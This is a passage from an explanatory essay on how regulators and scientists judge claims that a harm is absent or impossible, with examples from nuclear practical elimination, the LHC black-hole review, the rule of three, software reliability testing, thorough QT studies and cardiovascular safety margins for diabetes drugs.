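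Independent checking matters because applicants gain from optimism, and it is most useful before the activity begins. The EU checks only a sample of chemical files, and does so late, but it can order a missing study, which gives companies some reason to take their justifications seriously. A company that declares its own ingredient GRAS faces no comparable check unless something goes wrong. Publication can partly make up for a missing official check, since rivals, academics and campaigners can then find the errors. The GRAS standard assumes publication, but the law permits secrecy, which prevents this outside scrutiny.

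The FDA has a much better waiver for substances that migrate from packaging into food. Under its "threshold of regulation", a company can avoid the usual approval if the substance would make up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of a person's diet. The FDA derived the figure from the measured potencies of hundreds of known carcinogens. At that concentration, most of them would add less than one in a million to a person's lifetime risk of cancer. The FDA therefore does not have to assume that an untested substance is harmless, because the expected harm is small even if the substance turns out to cause cancer.

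The company must still estimate how much of the substance people will eat and search the existing literature for signs of toxicity. A known carcinogen does not qualify at any dose. The FDA reviews the request before granting the exemption and can withdraw it if new evidence shows that people eat more of the substance than the company estimated. The agency's 2026 proposal would open a revised version of this route to substances added directly to food.

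## Arguments that the harm is physically impossible

An applicant who can show that a harm would break a law of nature needs neither a test nor a waiver. Few can show this, because they must also get the facts of the case right and reason without error. Nuclear safety has detailed guidance for such claims. The best-known claim of this kind comes from physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva.

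### Practical elimination in a nuclear plant

A nuclear plant has several layers of protection, each meant to work if the one before it fails, but a few accidents would defeat every layer at once. If the steel vessel around the reactor core burst, for example, the core would lose its cooling, and fragments could tear open the containment, the sealed structure that keeps radioactive material in. No backup system can cope with that, so the designer has to argue that the vessel will not burst.

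Engineers have called this practical elimination since the early 1990s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safety standards many countries write into their own rules, explains how to apply the concept in its guide SSG-88, *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (2024). The concept covers only accidents that nobody could reasonably bring under control and that would lead to an early or large release of radioactive material. A release is early if people outside the plant would need protective measures that probably could not be taken in time. It is large if protective measures limited in area and duration would not be enough.

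The designer begins by listing the sequences of events that could lead to such a release, working in two directions. One starts from whatever could break the containment, such as a hydrogen explosion, and asks which accidents could produce it. The other starts from each series of failures that could melt the fuel and traces the effect on the containment. The search covers every building where fuel is stored and every operating mode, including refuelling, when the containment may be open. The IAEA sorts the results into five groups:

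- sudden core damage that also breaks the containment early
- other early failures of the containment
- late failures of the containment
- releases that bypass the containment
- serious damage to used fuel in its storage pool

The designer is not allowed to drop an item because it seems improbable. A proof that one sequence is impossible does not cover sequences that nobody listed.

For each group, the designer can then show either that the sequence is physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, that it is extremely unlikely. A sequence is physically impossible if the reactor's inherent characteristics and the laws of nature rule it out. A demonstration of impossibility may not rely on operators or on active components, such as pumps that have to start. The IAEA prefers this kind of demonstration but accepts that it works only in very specific cases.

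Whether an accident can be called physically impossible may depend on the reactor's design. If a core melts while its cooling system is still at high pressure, molten fuel can spray into the containment and violently heat the air inside. In a pressurised heavy-water reactor, the fuel sits in separate pressure tubes, which fail quickly when the fuel overheats. The pressure escapes before much of the core can melt, so the IAEA classes the spray as physically impossible in this design. In an ordinary pressurised-water reactor, a thick steel vessel holds the pressure in, so the designer adds valves that operators open to release it once a meltdown has become unavoidable. Because the valves could stick or the operators could hesitate, the designer can claim only that the accident is extremely unlikely.

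A demonstration by the second route needs enough equipment and procedures to prevent the accident, evidence that they would work with a margin to spare in a real accident, and enough independence between them that one fault does not disable them all. The designer must validate the computer models and test whether the conclusion still holds when poorly known quantities change. If people have to act, the designer must also assess whether they would have the information, training and time. Calculated accident probabilities can support the case, but meeting a numerical target is not enough. For the reactor vessel, which has no backup, most of the evidence concerns the metal's composition, its freedom from defects, how cracks would grow in it, and how inspectors would find them. All of this goes into the plant's safety analysis report, which the regulator can check step by step.

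Even an argument that a harm is physically impossible depends on more than physics. The IAEA's examples of impossibility include a power surge caused by a slug of water with too little boron, which restrains the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. A designer can rule out this surge by showing that only a small volume of such water could enter the core. This claim depends on the plant's pipes and tanks as well as on how neutrons behave, so a later modification could make it false. The IAEA therefore recognises that a plant may need operational measures throughout its life to keep the design assumptions true.

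### The collider and the cosmic rays

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Before it started in 2008, critics feared that it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. No regulator had demanded a safety study, but CERN, the European laboratory that runs the collider, commissioned one from five physicists, four of whom worked there. Their report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), argued that equivalent collisions had already happened many times in nature.

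Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some with far more energy than any accelerator can provide. To match a head-on collision in the collider, a cosmic ray that hits a stationary proton needs about 10<sup>17</sup> electronvolts. Measured rates imply that about 250,000 such particles strike the Earth every second, or more than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> since the planet formed. Physicists expected the collider's two main detectors together to record about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> collisions over the planned life of the experiments. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of roughly 100,000 such programmes, and the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area, has survived the equivalent of about a billion.

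This is a null result from an enormous sample, and it requires no theory of what the collisions might produce. It applies well to some of the feared disasters, such as a "vacuum bubble", a region of more stable space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Such a bubble would be equally deadly whether it was made by a cosmic ray or in a laboratory.

The comparison with cosmic rays is weaker for black holes. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving at close to the speed of light. In the collider, two protons with equal energies meet head-on and their motions can cancel, which may leave a product slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. A fast black hole without electric charge would pass through the Earth, while a slow one could stay and grow. The Earth's survival under cosmic rays is therefore almost no evidence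 that uncharged black holes made in a collider would be harmless.

Ellis and colleagues acknowledged the difference and gave several more reasons why no disaster would follow. Each matters only if the reasons before it fail.

| Reason for expecting no disaster | What would have to be true for it to fail |
|---|---|
| In Einstein's theory, gravity between particles is far too weak for the collider to make a black hole | Space has extra dimensions in which gravity becomes strong at very short distances |
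| A tiny black hole would vanish almost at once, through Hawking radiation or by decaying into the kinds of particle that made it | Basic principles of quantum mechanics or general relativity are wrong (physicists broadly accept Hawking radiation but have not observed it directly) |
| Most black holes would have an electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped the ones that cosmic rays made, and it has survived them | Black holes lose their charge but do not evaporate, although the two processes rest on very similar principles |
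| A trapped black hole would take billions of years to do any harm | Only one or two extra dimensions matter at this scale, which would let it grow faster |
| Fast-growing black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see | The astrophysics is wrong, for example about cosmic rays or the ages of the stars |

The last reason answers the problem of slow black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano worked it out in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). A white dwarf, the burnt-out core of a star, packs roughly the mass of the Sun into a ball about the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is denser still. Both contain enough matter to stop even a fast, uncharged black hole. Black holes that grow slowly inside the Earth would be harmless for longer than the planet will exist. Any that grow quickly there would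 also grow quickly inside a white dwarf, so if cosmic rays made them, they would have destroyed the star long before it reached its observed age. Astronomers see old white dwarfs, so cosmic rays do not make fast-growing black holes, and neither will the collider.

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson accuses CERN's reviewers of overstating this argument. A 2003 CERN report had argued that any black holes would evaporate. When physicists began to question that, the 2008 reviewers relied on cosmic rays instead. Giddings and Mangano had conceded that they could not guarantee that the Earth would trap black holes produced by cosmic rays in every scenario, and their case ultimately depended on eight white dwarfs. The reviewers nevertheless wrote that "the planet still exists" and that black holes presented "no conceivable danger".

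The criticism is partly fair. The reviewers explained the problem of slow products two sections later and used the dense stars to answer it. But a reader who stopped at the sentence about the planet would have taken away an argument that does not work for uncharged black holes. The evidence from eight stars also cannot establish that there is "no conceivable danger". The summary of *The end of the world at the Large Hadron Collider?* (Peskin, 2008), a commentary by an outside physicist, says only that the new arguments "constrain the possibility" of dangerous black holes.

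### The chance that the argument is wrong

A proof that something cannot happen may itself contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Of these quantities, a safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. The second half of the formula covers the case in which the argument is flawed.

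Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid but gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 if it does. The case where the argument is sound contributes about 1 in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 1 in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so lowering the reported figure to zero would hardly change the total.

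This makes extremely small figures hard to use. Johnson reports in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup> for a black-hole disaster. Such a number can describe the risk only if we assume the physics is right, and nobody can be that sure of a chain of reasoning.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know errors can be fatal. Longer arguments also have more steps that could be wrong. One safety analysis for an earlier American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), took about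 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the calculation, in the underlying theory, and in the model, which is the simplified description to which the theory is applied. A model can be wrong even when the theory and the arithmetic are right. *LHC Black Hole Reassurance* (4gravitons, 2024) recounts a calculation that was too simple. The blogger had calculated that a black hole inside the Earth, swallowing only what fell into it, would not double in size before the stars burned out. A friend then found the much more thorough paper by Giddings and Mangano.

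A model error of this kind had deadly results on 1 March 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, a fusion fuel, when neutrons hit it, and they treated the heavier lithium-7 as inert. But the explosion's very fast neutrons also split lithium-7, which released more tritium and more neutrons. According to Ord and colleagues, lithium-7 contributed most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

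The designers were expert physicists who knew how high the stakes were. Their predicted range allowed for uncertainty about the reactions in their model, but not for a reaction they had left out. They might have found the mistake by firing fast neutrons at lithium-7 in a laboratory, but people who believe a material is inert have little reason to order that experiment. An argument that a harm is impossible can therefore keep people from doing the dedicated study that would refute it.

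One weak point in the formula is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. A mistake in a safety argument does not make the activity dangerous, just as a badly justified waiver does not make a chemical toxic, so this probability could be far lower than the illustrative 1 in 1,000. If it is 1 in a million, the total risk in the example is 2 in a billion.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how likely disaster would be if the safety argument were flawed, so for the collider they calculated how low that probability would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the world's population at the time. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiment, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%.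 They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument, and they concluded that the safety review should not be treated as final.

The 0.15% estimate may be too strict, because it depends on what counts as a flaw. A mistake in the dense-star calculation would make the review as a whole unsound, but physicists would still expect black holes to evaporate. A disaster would require a flaw in every layer of the argument, and 0.15% is easier to defend as the chance of a flaw in just one.

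Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no known mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world and the risks cancel out. Their formula therefore matters in practice only when someone has described a way the harm could happen. They accept that their paper may be mistaken, but even a reader who is 90% sure that it is should raise a reported risk of 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million.

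### Independent arguments and outside review

The usual answer to hidden flaws is to add a second argument and ask outsiders to check both. In the earlier example, suppose a second argument also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, for reasons unrelated to the first. Both are then flawed once in a million cases, and the total risk falls from 1 in a million to about 2 in a billion. The risk falls this far only if the flaws are unrelated. If one flaw in ten affects both arguments, both are flawed about once in 10,000 cases, and the total risk is about 1 in 10 million.

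Two arguments about strangelets are nearly independent. Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues pointed out that cosmic rays had struck the surface of the Moon for billions of years without converting it. This argument requires an assumption about how fast the strangelets would be moving, because fast ones might break up before they did any damage. They also pointed out that cosmic rays collide in interstellar space, where clouds that later form stars would sweep up the products. An error about speed would not affect this second argument, which instead requires strangelets to last long enough to end up in a star.

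If the argument from Hawking radiation fails, the argument from the Earth's survival becomes stronger. Hawking radiation and the process by which a black hole would lose its charge rest on very similar principles, so if physicists are wrong about the first, they are probably wrong about the second too. The black hole would then survive but stay charged, and the Earth would already have stopped many like it without harm. The dense stars provide a further check that relies mainly on astronomy. The collider's safety case is therefore a good deal stronger than any one of its parts, as Ord and colleagues recognised.

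The outside review is weaker evidence. The President of CERN's Council asked the laboratory's Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion. According to the committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, a panel of five scientists examined the safety review and the paper by Giddings and Mangano. The CERN Courier reported that the panel endorsed the approach and that the full committee of 20 unanimously approved its conclusion. CERN described the committee's members as independent and external, and the papers also passed peer review at scientific journals. But Mangano had helped to write both documents, so their agreement added little. The panel members were physicists, well placed to find an error in a calculation but likely to share any mistaken belief common in physics.

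The safety review for RHIC missed a gap in its argument, which the cosmologist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found in 2005, after the machine had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare survival is. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year. The episode supports Ord and colleagues' claim that expert arguments contain unnoticed flaws, although this flaw turned out not to matter. The survival of white dwarfs is not subject to the same bias, because people on Earth would have been around to notice if the stars were missing.

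Ord and colleagues recommend a tougher form of review, in which one team tries to assess the risk objectively, another tries to show that the danger is real, and each repeatedly criticises the other. They also recommend arguments that make testable predictions. Ellis and colleagues made such an argument about strangelets, which they considered about as likely to form in the heat of the LHC's collisions as an ice cube in a furnace. The theory behind this argument had already fitted measurements at RHIC, and the first thousand collisions of heavy nuclei at the LHC would be enough to begin testing it there.

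A regulator can also prepare for the argument to be wrong. Under the IAEA's guide, a plant still needs emergency plans after its designer has shown that the worst accidents are practically eliminated. These plans limit the harm from a flaw that nobody has found. The dispute over Britain's Hinkley Point C power station raised the question of whether a government's duties to other countries can exclude very unlikely accidents. CERN had no equivalent to emergency plans, since nobody can evacuate the Earth, so its case for safety rested entirely on the argument.

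## Tests and operating records that show no harm

Few applicants can prove from physics that a harm is impossible, so most point to tests, trials or years of operation in which the harm did not happen. No matter how long such a record is, the true rate of harm could still be above zero, and simple arithmetic shows how high it could be.

### What a clean run can rule out

Suppose that each use of a product causes a harm with probability *p*, and that one use does not affect the next. The chance of *n* uses in a row without the harm is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks as *p* grows. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, statisticians look for the *p* at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

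(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for small early trials in patients. The formula gives an upper confidence bound, which is the highest rate of harm still compatible with the data at a stated confidence level, here 95%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n* once *n* is above about 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations.

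| Trials without the harm | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

If a complication affects 1% of patients, a surgeon still has about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 300 operations, so a clean record of that length can't quite rule out a 1% rate. With no complications in *n* operations, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. A single complication raises it to about 4.7/*n*, so counting one doubtful case can increase the bound by more than half.

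The formula also assumes that someone would have noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "zero events" reported to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the researchers would have noticed only one case in five, the bound is five times as high, and 300 clean trials are consistent with a rate of 5%. A month of follow-up cannot detect a cancer that takes ten years to appear. Trials that share a cause of failure also provide less evidence. If 300 samples come from only ten batches and the defect affects whole batches, the bound is closer to 26% than to 1%.

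Many harms have causes other than the product, so even a harmless product is unlikely to have a clean record. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller suspected of harming the liver. The researchers planned for 1,250 patients. If none had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in such a group even without the drug, so they added patients who had not taken it to find out whether its users had more liver problems than other people.

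The bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. When doctors report a side effect only after a drug is on sale, companies use 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of patients in the earlier trials, to choose the frequency listed in the product information. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. If 1,000 patients took the drug in trials and none had a reaction that affects one person in a million, the bound is still 3 in 1,000. It is that high because the trials were small, and a larger trial with no cases would lower it.

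### One failure in a billion hours

Tests of a machine in continuous use are measured in hours instead of trials. To show by testing that a system fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, an aircraft maker would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure. That would take about 340,000 years with one unit running day and night, or 1,000 years with a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

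Requiring no more than one failure in a billion hours is reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has several systems this critical. But showing that a system meets the requirement is difficult.

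Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, made the same case in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate. They concluded that no feasible amount of testing can measure reliability at this level, and that the usual workarounds lead to the same problem in another form.

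Developers can instead find and fix faults until the program stops failing, then extrapolate from the trend. Testing tends to expose the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each further improvement takes longer. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and strictly speaking, any failure-free hours before the repair were run on a different program. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to become confident that a repair had introduced no new fault, except by running the repaired program for a long time.

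Another approach is redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the computer acts on the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are difficult for everybody.

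Testing whether very reliable versions fail independently is as hard as testing how reliable they are. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. After a hundred years of testing, the engineers would probably have seen no joint failure. If they took that as proof of independence, they would estimate the system's failure rate at about 3 failures in 10 billion hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

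Littlewood and Strigini used Bayes' rule to show that someone with no prior opinion, who has watched a program run for *t* hours without failing, should give even odds that it will run for another *t*. For that person, after 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that the program runs for the next 10,000 without one is about 9%. Anyone who claims a typical life of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test must therefore be relying mostly on what they believed before the test.

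That belief needs evidence too. A company might point to its record with earlier products but, again assuming no prior opinion, ten successes in ten projects would justify giving the next only about a 92% chance of success. The projects also have to be alike, and engineers have no good way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Combining a good company record with a clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but in their analysis not dramatically more.

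Some complex products turn out to be extremely reliable. American telephone switches, an example Littlewood and Strigini mention, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The operators knew the switches were this reliable because they had run many copies for a long time. A regulator who must decide before the first copy goes into service has no such record.

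Computers are now fast enough to simulate far more hours of operation than anyone could test in 1993. Returning to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this makes longer tests feasible, but point out that the simulator may be unrealistic and that the program checking the answers may not recognise a wrong one. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show, since much stronger evidence is possible for a few lines of code in a reactor's shutdown system than for an air traffic control network.

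Some engineers drew the opposite conclusion from the 1993 argument. They reasoned that if nobody can demonstrate one in a billion, certifiers are right to check only that the developers followed good practice. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice does not guarantee the result, and that the industry has collected little evidence of how often it succeeds. They would rather have regulators admit to limited confidence, or set a less demanding requirement at first and defend it openly as an acceptable risk. That seems right, because a stated requirement that no evidence could meet gives the public a false idea of what the regulator knows.

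### No significant difference

When a harm also occurs without the product, researchers compare people who were exposed to the product with people who were not. A small study can easily find "no significant difference" between the groups even when the difference is large. That result therefore does not prove that the groups are the same, though an applicant may present it as proof.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins in the gullet. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data, included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. The trial had a 5% chance of reaching statistical significance if the treatments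 differed by the amount the researchers cared about. By convention, it would have had the same chance if they did not differ at all, so the null result was almost no evidence against a difference of that size.

Only 30% of 71 "negative" trials published in a leading medical journal in 1978 and 1979 were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting a 50% difference between treatments, and a similar sample from 1988 was no better. Treating a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect can also hide a benefit. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had statistically significant results, but together the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%.

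Researchers who rerun published experiments have sometimes counted a replication as successful when neither the original nor the rerun found a significant result. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) object in *Replication of null results* that anyone can achieve such a success by using few enough subjects.

The remedy is the equivalence test that Adelman proposed for toxic chemicals, with the largest acceptable harm (the margin) set in advance. For safety claims the test is one-sided, because a product that is safer than expected is not a problem. The applicant passes only if the whole confidence interval for the harm lies below the margin. Halsey (2025) recommends such tests to biologists in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*.

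The two tests can disagree in both directions. In this invented example, the margin is a 10% rise in some disease:

| Change in disease compatible with the data | Ordinary test | Test against the margin |
|---|---|---|
| From a 20% fall to a 30% rise | No significant difference | Fails |
| From a 3% fall to a 6% rise | No significant difference | Passes |
| From a 2% rise to a 7% rise | Significant harm | Passes |
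| From a 5% rise to a 20% rise | Significant harm | Fails |

The first row is the typical small study, and failing the test against the margin gives the company a reason to enrol more people. The third row is harder to accept, because the company passes after showing that its product does people a small amount of harm, which whoever set the margin had already decided to tolerate.

### The heart-rhythm study

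Drug regulators have designed a study around a margin to check for one side effect. Some drugs that aren't meant to treat the heart delay its electrical recovery after each beat. The delay appears on an electrocardiogram (ECG) as a longer QT interval and can trigger torsade de pointes, a sometimes fatal rhythm disturbance. Several drugs have left the market because of it.

Regulators look at the QT interval because it changes far more often than anyone dies, and most drug trials are too small to rule out rare deaths by counting them. Even drugs withdrawn for disturbing the heart's rhythm often did so in fewer than one patient in 10,000. By the rule of three, a company would need about 30,000 patients without a case to exclude that rate, and most drugs reach the market after trials in a few thousand.

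The standard method comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines. ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005) calls for most new drugs that enter the bloodstream to undergo a "thorough QT study", usually in healthy volunteers and early in development.

The researchers assign volunteers at random to the drug, a placebo or a positive control, which is a treatment already known to lengthen the QT interval. They test doses well above the intended one if volunteers can tolerate them, because some patients will have more drug in their blood than their doctor intended. They record ECGs throughout the period between doses, including around when the drug's concentration peaks, and correct the QT interval for heart rate. The specialists who read the ECGs should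 not know which treatment each volunteer received.

At each time point, the researchers subtract the average change on placebo from the average change on the drug. They take the largest of these differences and calculate its one-sided 95% upper confidence bound. The study is negative if that bound is below 10 milliseconds. ICH chose this figure to give reasonable assurance that the true average effect is no more than about 5 milliseconds. Drugs with effects that small do not appear to cause torsade de pointes.

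Suppose a study estimates a delay of 3 milliseconds with a standard error of 1.5. The upper bound is about 5.5, so the study is negative, even though the drug has a statistically significant effect. A less precise study with the same estimate and a standard error of 5 has an upper bound of about 11.2, so it is positive, even though the effect is far from significant. The burden of imprecision falls on the company, because a positive study almost always means more ECG monitoring in later trials.

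A study might also miss a real effect because of faulty equipment, poor ECG reading or volunteers who did not take their pills. The narrow confidence interval would not reveal this. That is the purpose of the positive control. ICH (2022) sets two conditions for it:

- The control must lengthen the interval by a statistically significant amount, which shows that the study can detect an increase at all.
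- The results must show that the study could detect an increase of about 5 milliseconds. A control with a much larger effect is not enough by itself, though researchers can look at other times, when its effect is closer to 5.

The size and timing of the control's effect should also be similar to those in earlier studies. If the control's effect is weaker than usual, the study may be underestimating every effect, including the new drug's. The control directly measures the study's ability to detect an effect, which readers of most null results have to take on trust. Including it requires one extra group of volunteers.

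The margin itself rests on weaker evidence. ICH concedes that it is difficult to say which effect is too small to matter, and the claim that drugs with small effects do not appear to cause the disturbance is itself a null result. The margin also applies to average effects, so researchers have to look separately for individuals with extreme reactions. A positive study does not show that a drug disturbs the heart's rhythm, and some drugs lengthen the interval without doing much harm. Still, in roughly the first fifteen years of the guideline, no new drug left the market because of an unexpected effect on the QT interval.

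### When other evidence can replace the heart study

ICH has gradually allowed alternatives to the thorough study. Since 2015, a company can collect good ECGs in its early trials and model how the QT interval changes with the concentration of the drug in the blood. The upper bound must still be below 10 milliseconds at the highest concentration that patients are likely to reach. The company can omit the positive control if it has data from concentrations far enough above that level. An effect too small to see at an ordinary dose should be visible at a much larger one, so the high-dose data partly replace the control.

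For some drugs, neither design is possible. Researchers cannot give toxic cancer drugs to healthy volunteers, and patients may be too ill for a placebo group or above-normal doses. Companies used to be left with a statement that the drug had "no large QT effects", which did not rule out a moderate effect.

The questions and answers that ICH approved in 2022 let laboratory and animal results fill this gap if they are "double-negative", meaning that neither of two tests finds an effect. One test checks whether the drug blocks the hERG channel, through which potassium leaves heart cells as they recover from a beat. The other measures the QT interval in living animals. If both tests also meet quality standards, regulators can combine the results with the limited human data and conclude that the risk is low. According to FDA slides, about a quarter of the QT studies that companies submit to the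 agency fall into this category.

The substitution has a sound basis because most of the dangerous drugs cause the delay by blocking this one channel. The laboratory test checks for that blocking, and the animal test can detect some effects with other causes. Industry scientists have argued for going further and exempting nearly all drugs that are negative in both tests from detailed human studies. ICH did not go that far, and human ECGs remain part of the evidence.

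### Leaving out the two-year rat study

Before approving a drug for long-term use, regulators have traditionally wanted to see whether it causes cancer in rats over two years, close to the animals' natural lifespan. The study uses several hundred rats, often about 50 of each sex at each dose. If none of 50 animals develops a particular tumour, the true rate could still be 5.8%, a rate that would be disastrous in human patients. Researchers compensate for the small groups by giving high doses, but these can cause tumours in ways that do not occur in people.

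In 2011, Frank Sistare and colleagues from several drug companies examined 182 drugs that had already been tested for tumours in long-term rat studies. They asked whether three warning signs could have predicted the results: suspicious tissue changes in shorter rat studies, signs of hormonal disturbance, and damage to genes in laboratory tests. Of the 66 drugs that caused tumours in rats, 52 had shown at least one sign. Of the 76 drugs that had shown none, 62 caused no tumours.

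About 36% of all the drugs caused tumours in rats, as did 18% of those without a warning sign, so a clean set of short tests only halved the probability of tumours. The argument for omitting the rat study therefore depends on the researchers' judgement that the tumours caused by the fourteen drugs the signs missed were of doubtful relevance to humans. That changes the claim from "this drug will not cause tumours in rats" to "this drug will not cause cancer in people", which is the claim that matters but is harder to check.

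ICH then ran a prospective test. Companies wrote down their predictions before their two-year studies had finished, and regulators made their own. Recording the predictions first removed the temptation to explain away tumours that contradicted them. In about a quarter of cases, the company and the regulators agreed beforehand that the rat study would add nothing useful.

The resulting guideline, S1B(R1), took its final form in August 2022. A company can now seek the regulator's agreement to omit the rat study on the basis of six kinds of evidence: what the drug's target does in the body, what else the drug binds to, tissue changes in longer rat studies, hormonal effects, genetic damage and effects on the immune system. If this evidence leaves the human risk uncertain, the rat study is still worth doing. A mouse study is usually necessary whether or not the company does the rat study. Companies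 can omit the rat study for a drug that is likely to cause cancer as well as for one that is unlikely to, because in both cases two more years of testing in rats would not change the conclusion.

### Heart attacks and diabetes drugs

Margins are harder to set when the harm is common and the patients are already at risk of it. The FDA approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone because it lowered blood sugar. In 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials of the drug and found 43% higher odds of a heart attack among people who took it (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%). Diabetes itself damages the heart, so a diabetes drug that caused heart attacks would have defeated much of its purpose.

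In December 2008 the FDA told makers of new diabetes drugs to compare the rate of major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, with the rate in a control group. The result is a risk ratio, where 1 means no difference. The decision depended on the upper end of its 95% confidence interval:

| Upper end of the interval | What the company generally had to do |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | Run a large safety trial before approval |
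| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Run a further trial after approval to show that the upper end is below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | No further cardiovascular trial |

The two margins allowed a drug to be sold while better evidence was being gathered, but they required very different amounts of data. The precision of a risk ratio depends mainly on how many events occur. With two groups of equal size, the standard error of its logarithm is about 2 divided by the square root of the number of events. If a drug has no effect on risk, a 90% chance of meeting a margin *M* requires about (6.48 / ln *M*)<sup>2</sup> events, which is about 120 for a margin of 1.8 and about 610 for 1.3. If 2% of patients have an event each year, the stricter margin requires about 30,000 patient-years.

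Companies ran these trials on more than 100,000 patients. A trial of saxagliptin in 16,492 people found a ratio of 1.00, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.12, well within the margin. But a result within the margin is evidence only about the events in the main comparison. Those did not include hospitalization for heart failure, which was 27% more common among patients on the drug.

Other trials found benefits that nobody had required the companies to look for. Empagliflozin reduced deaths from cardiovascular causes by 38% in patients who already had heart disease, and liraglutide reduced major cardiovascular events by 13%. Doctors now prescribe both types of drug partly to protect the heart. A small study that found "no significant difference" would have passed an ordinary safety test without detecting these benefits.

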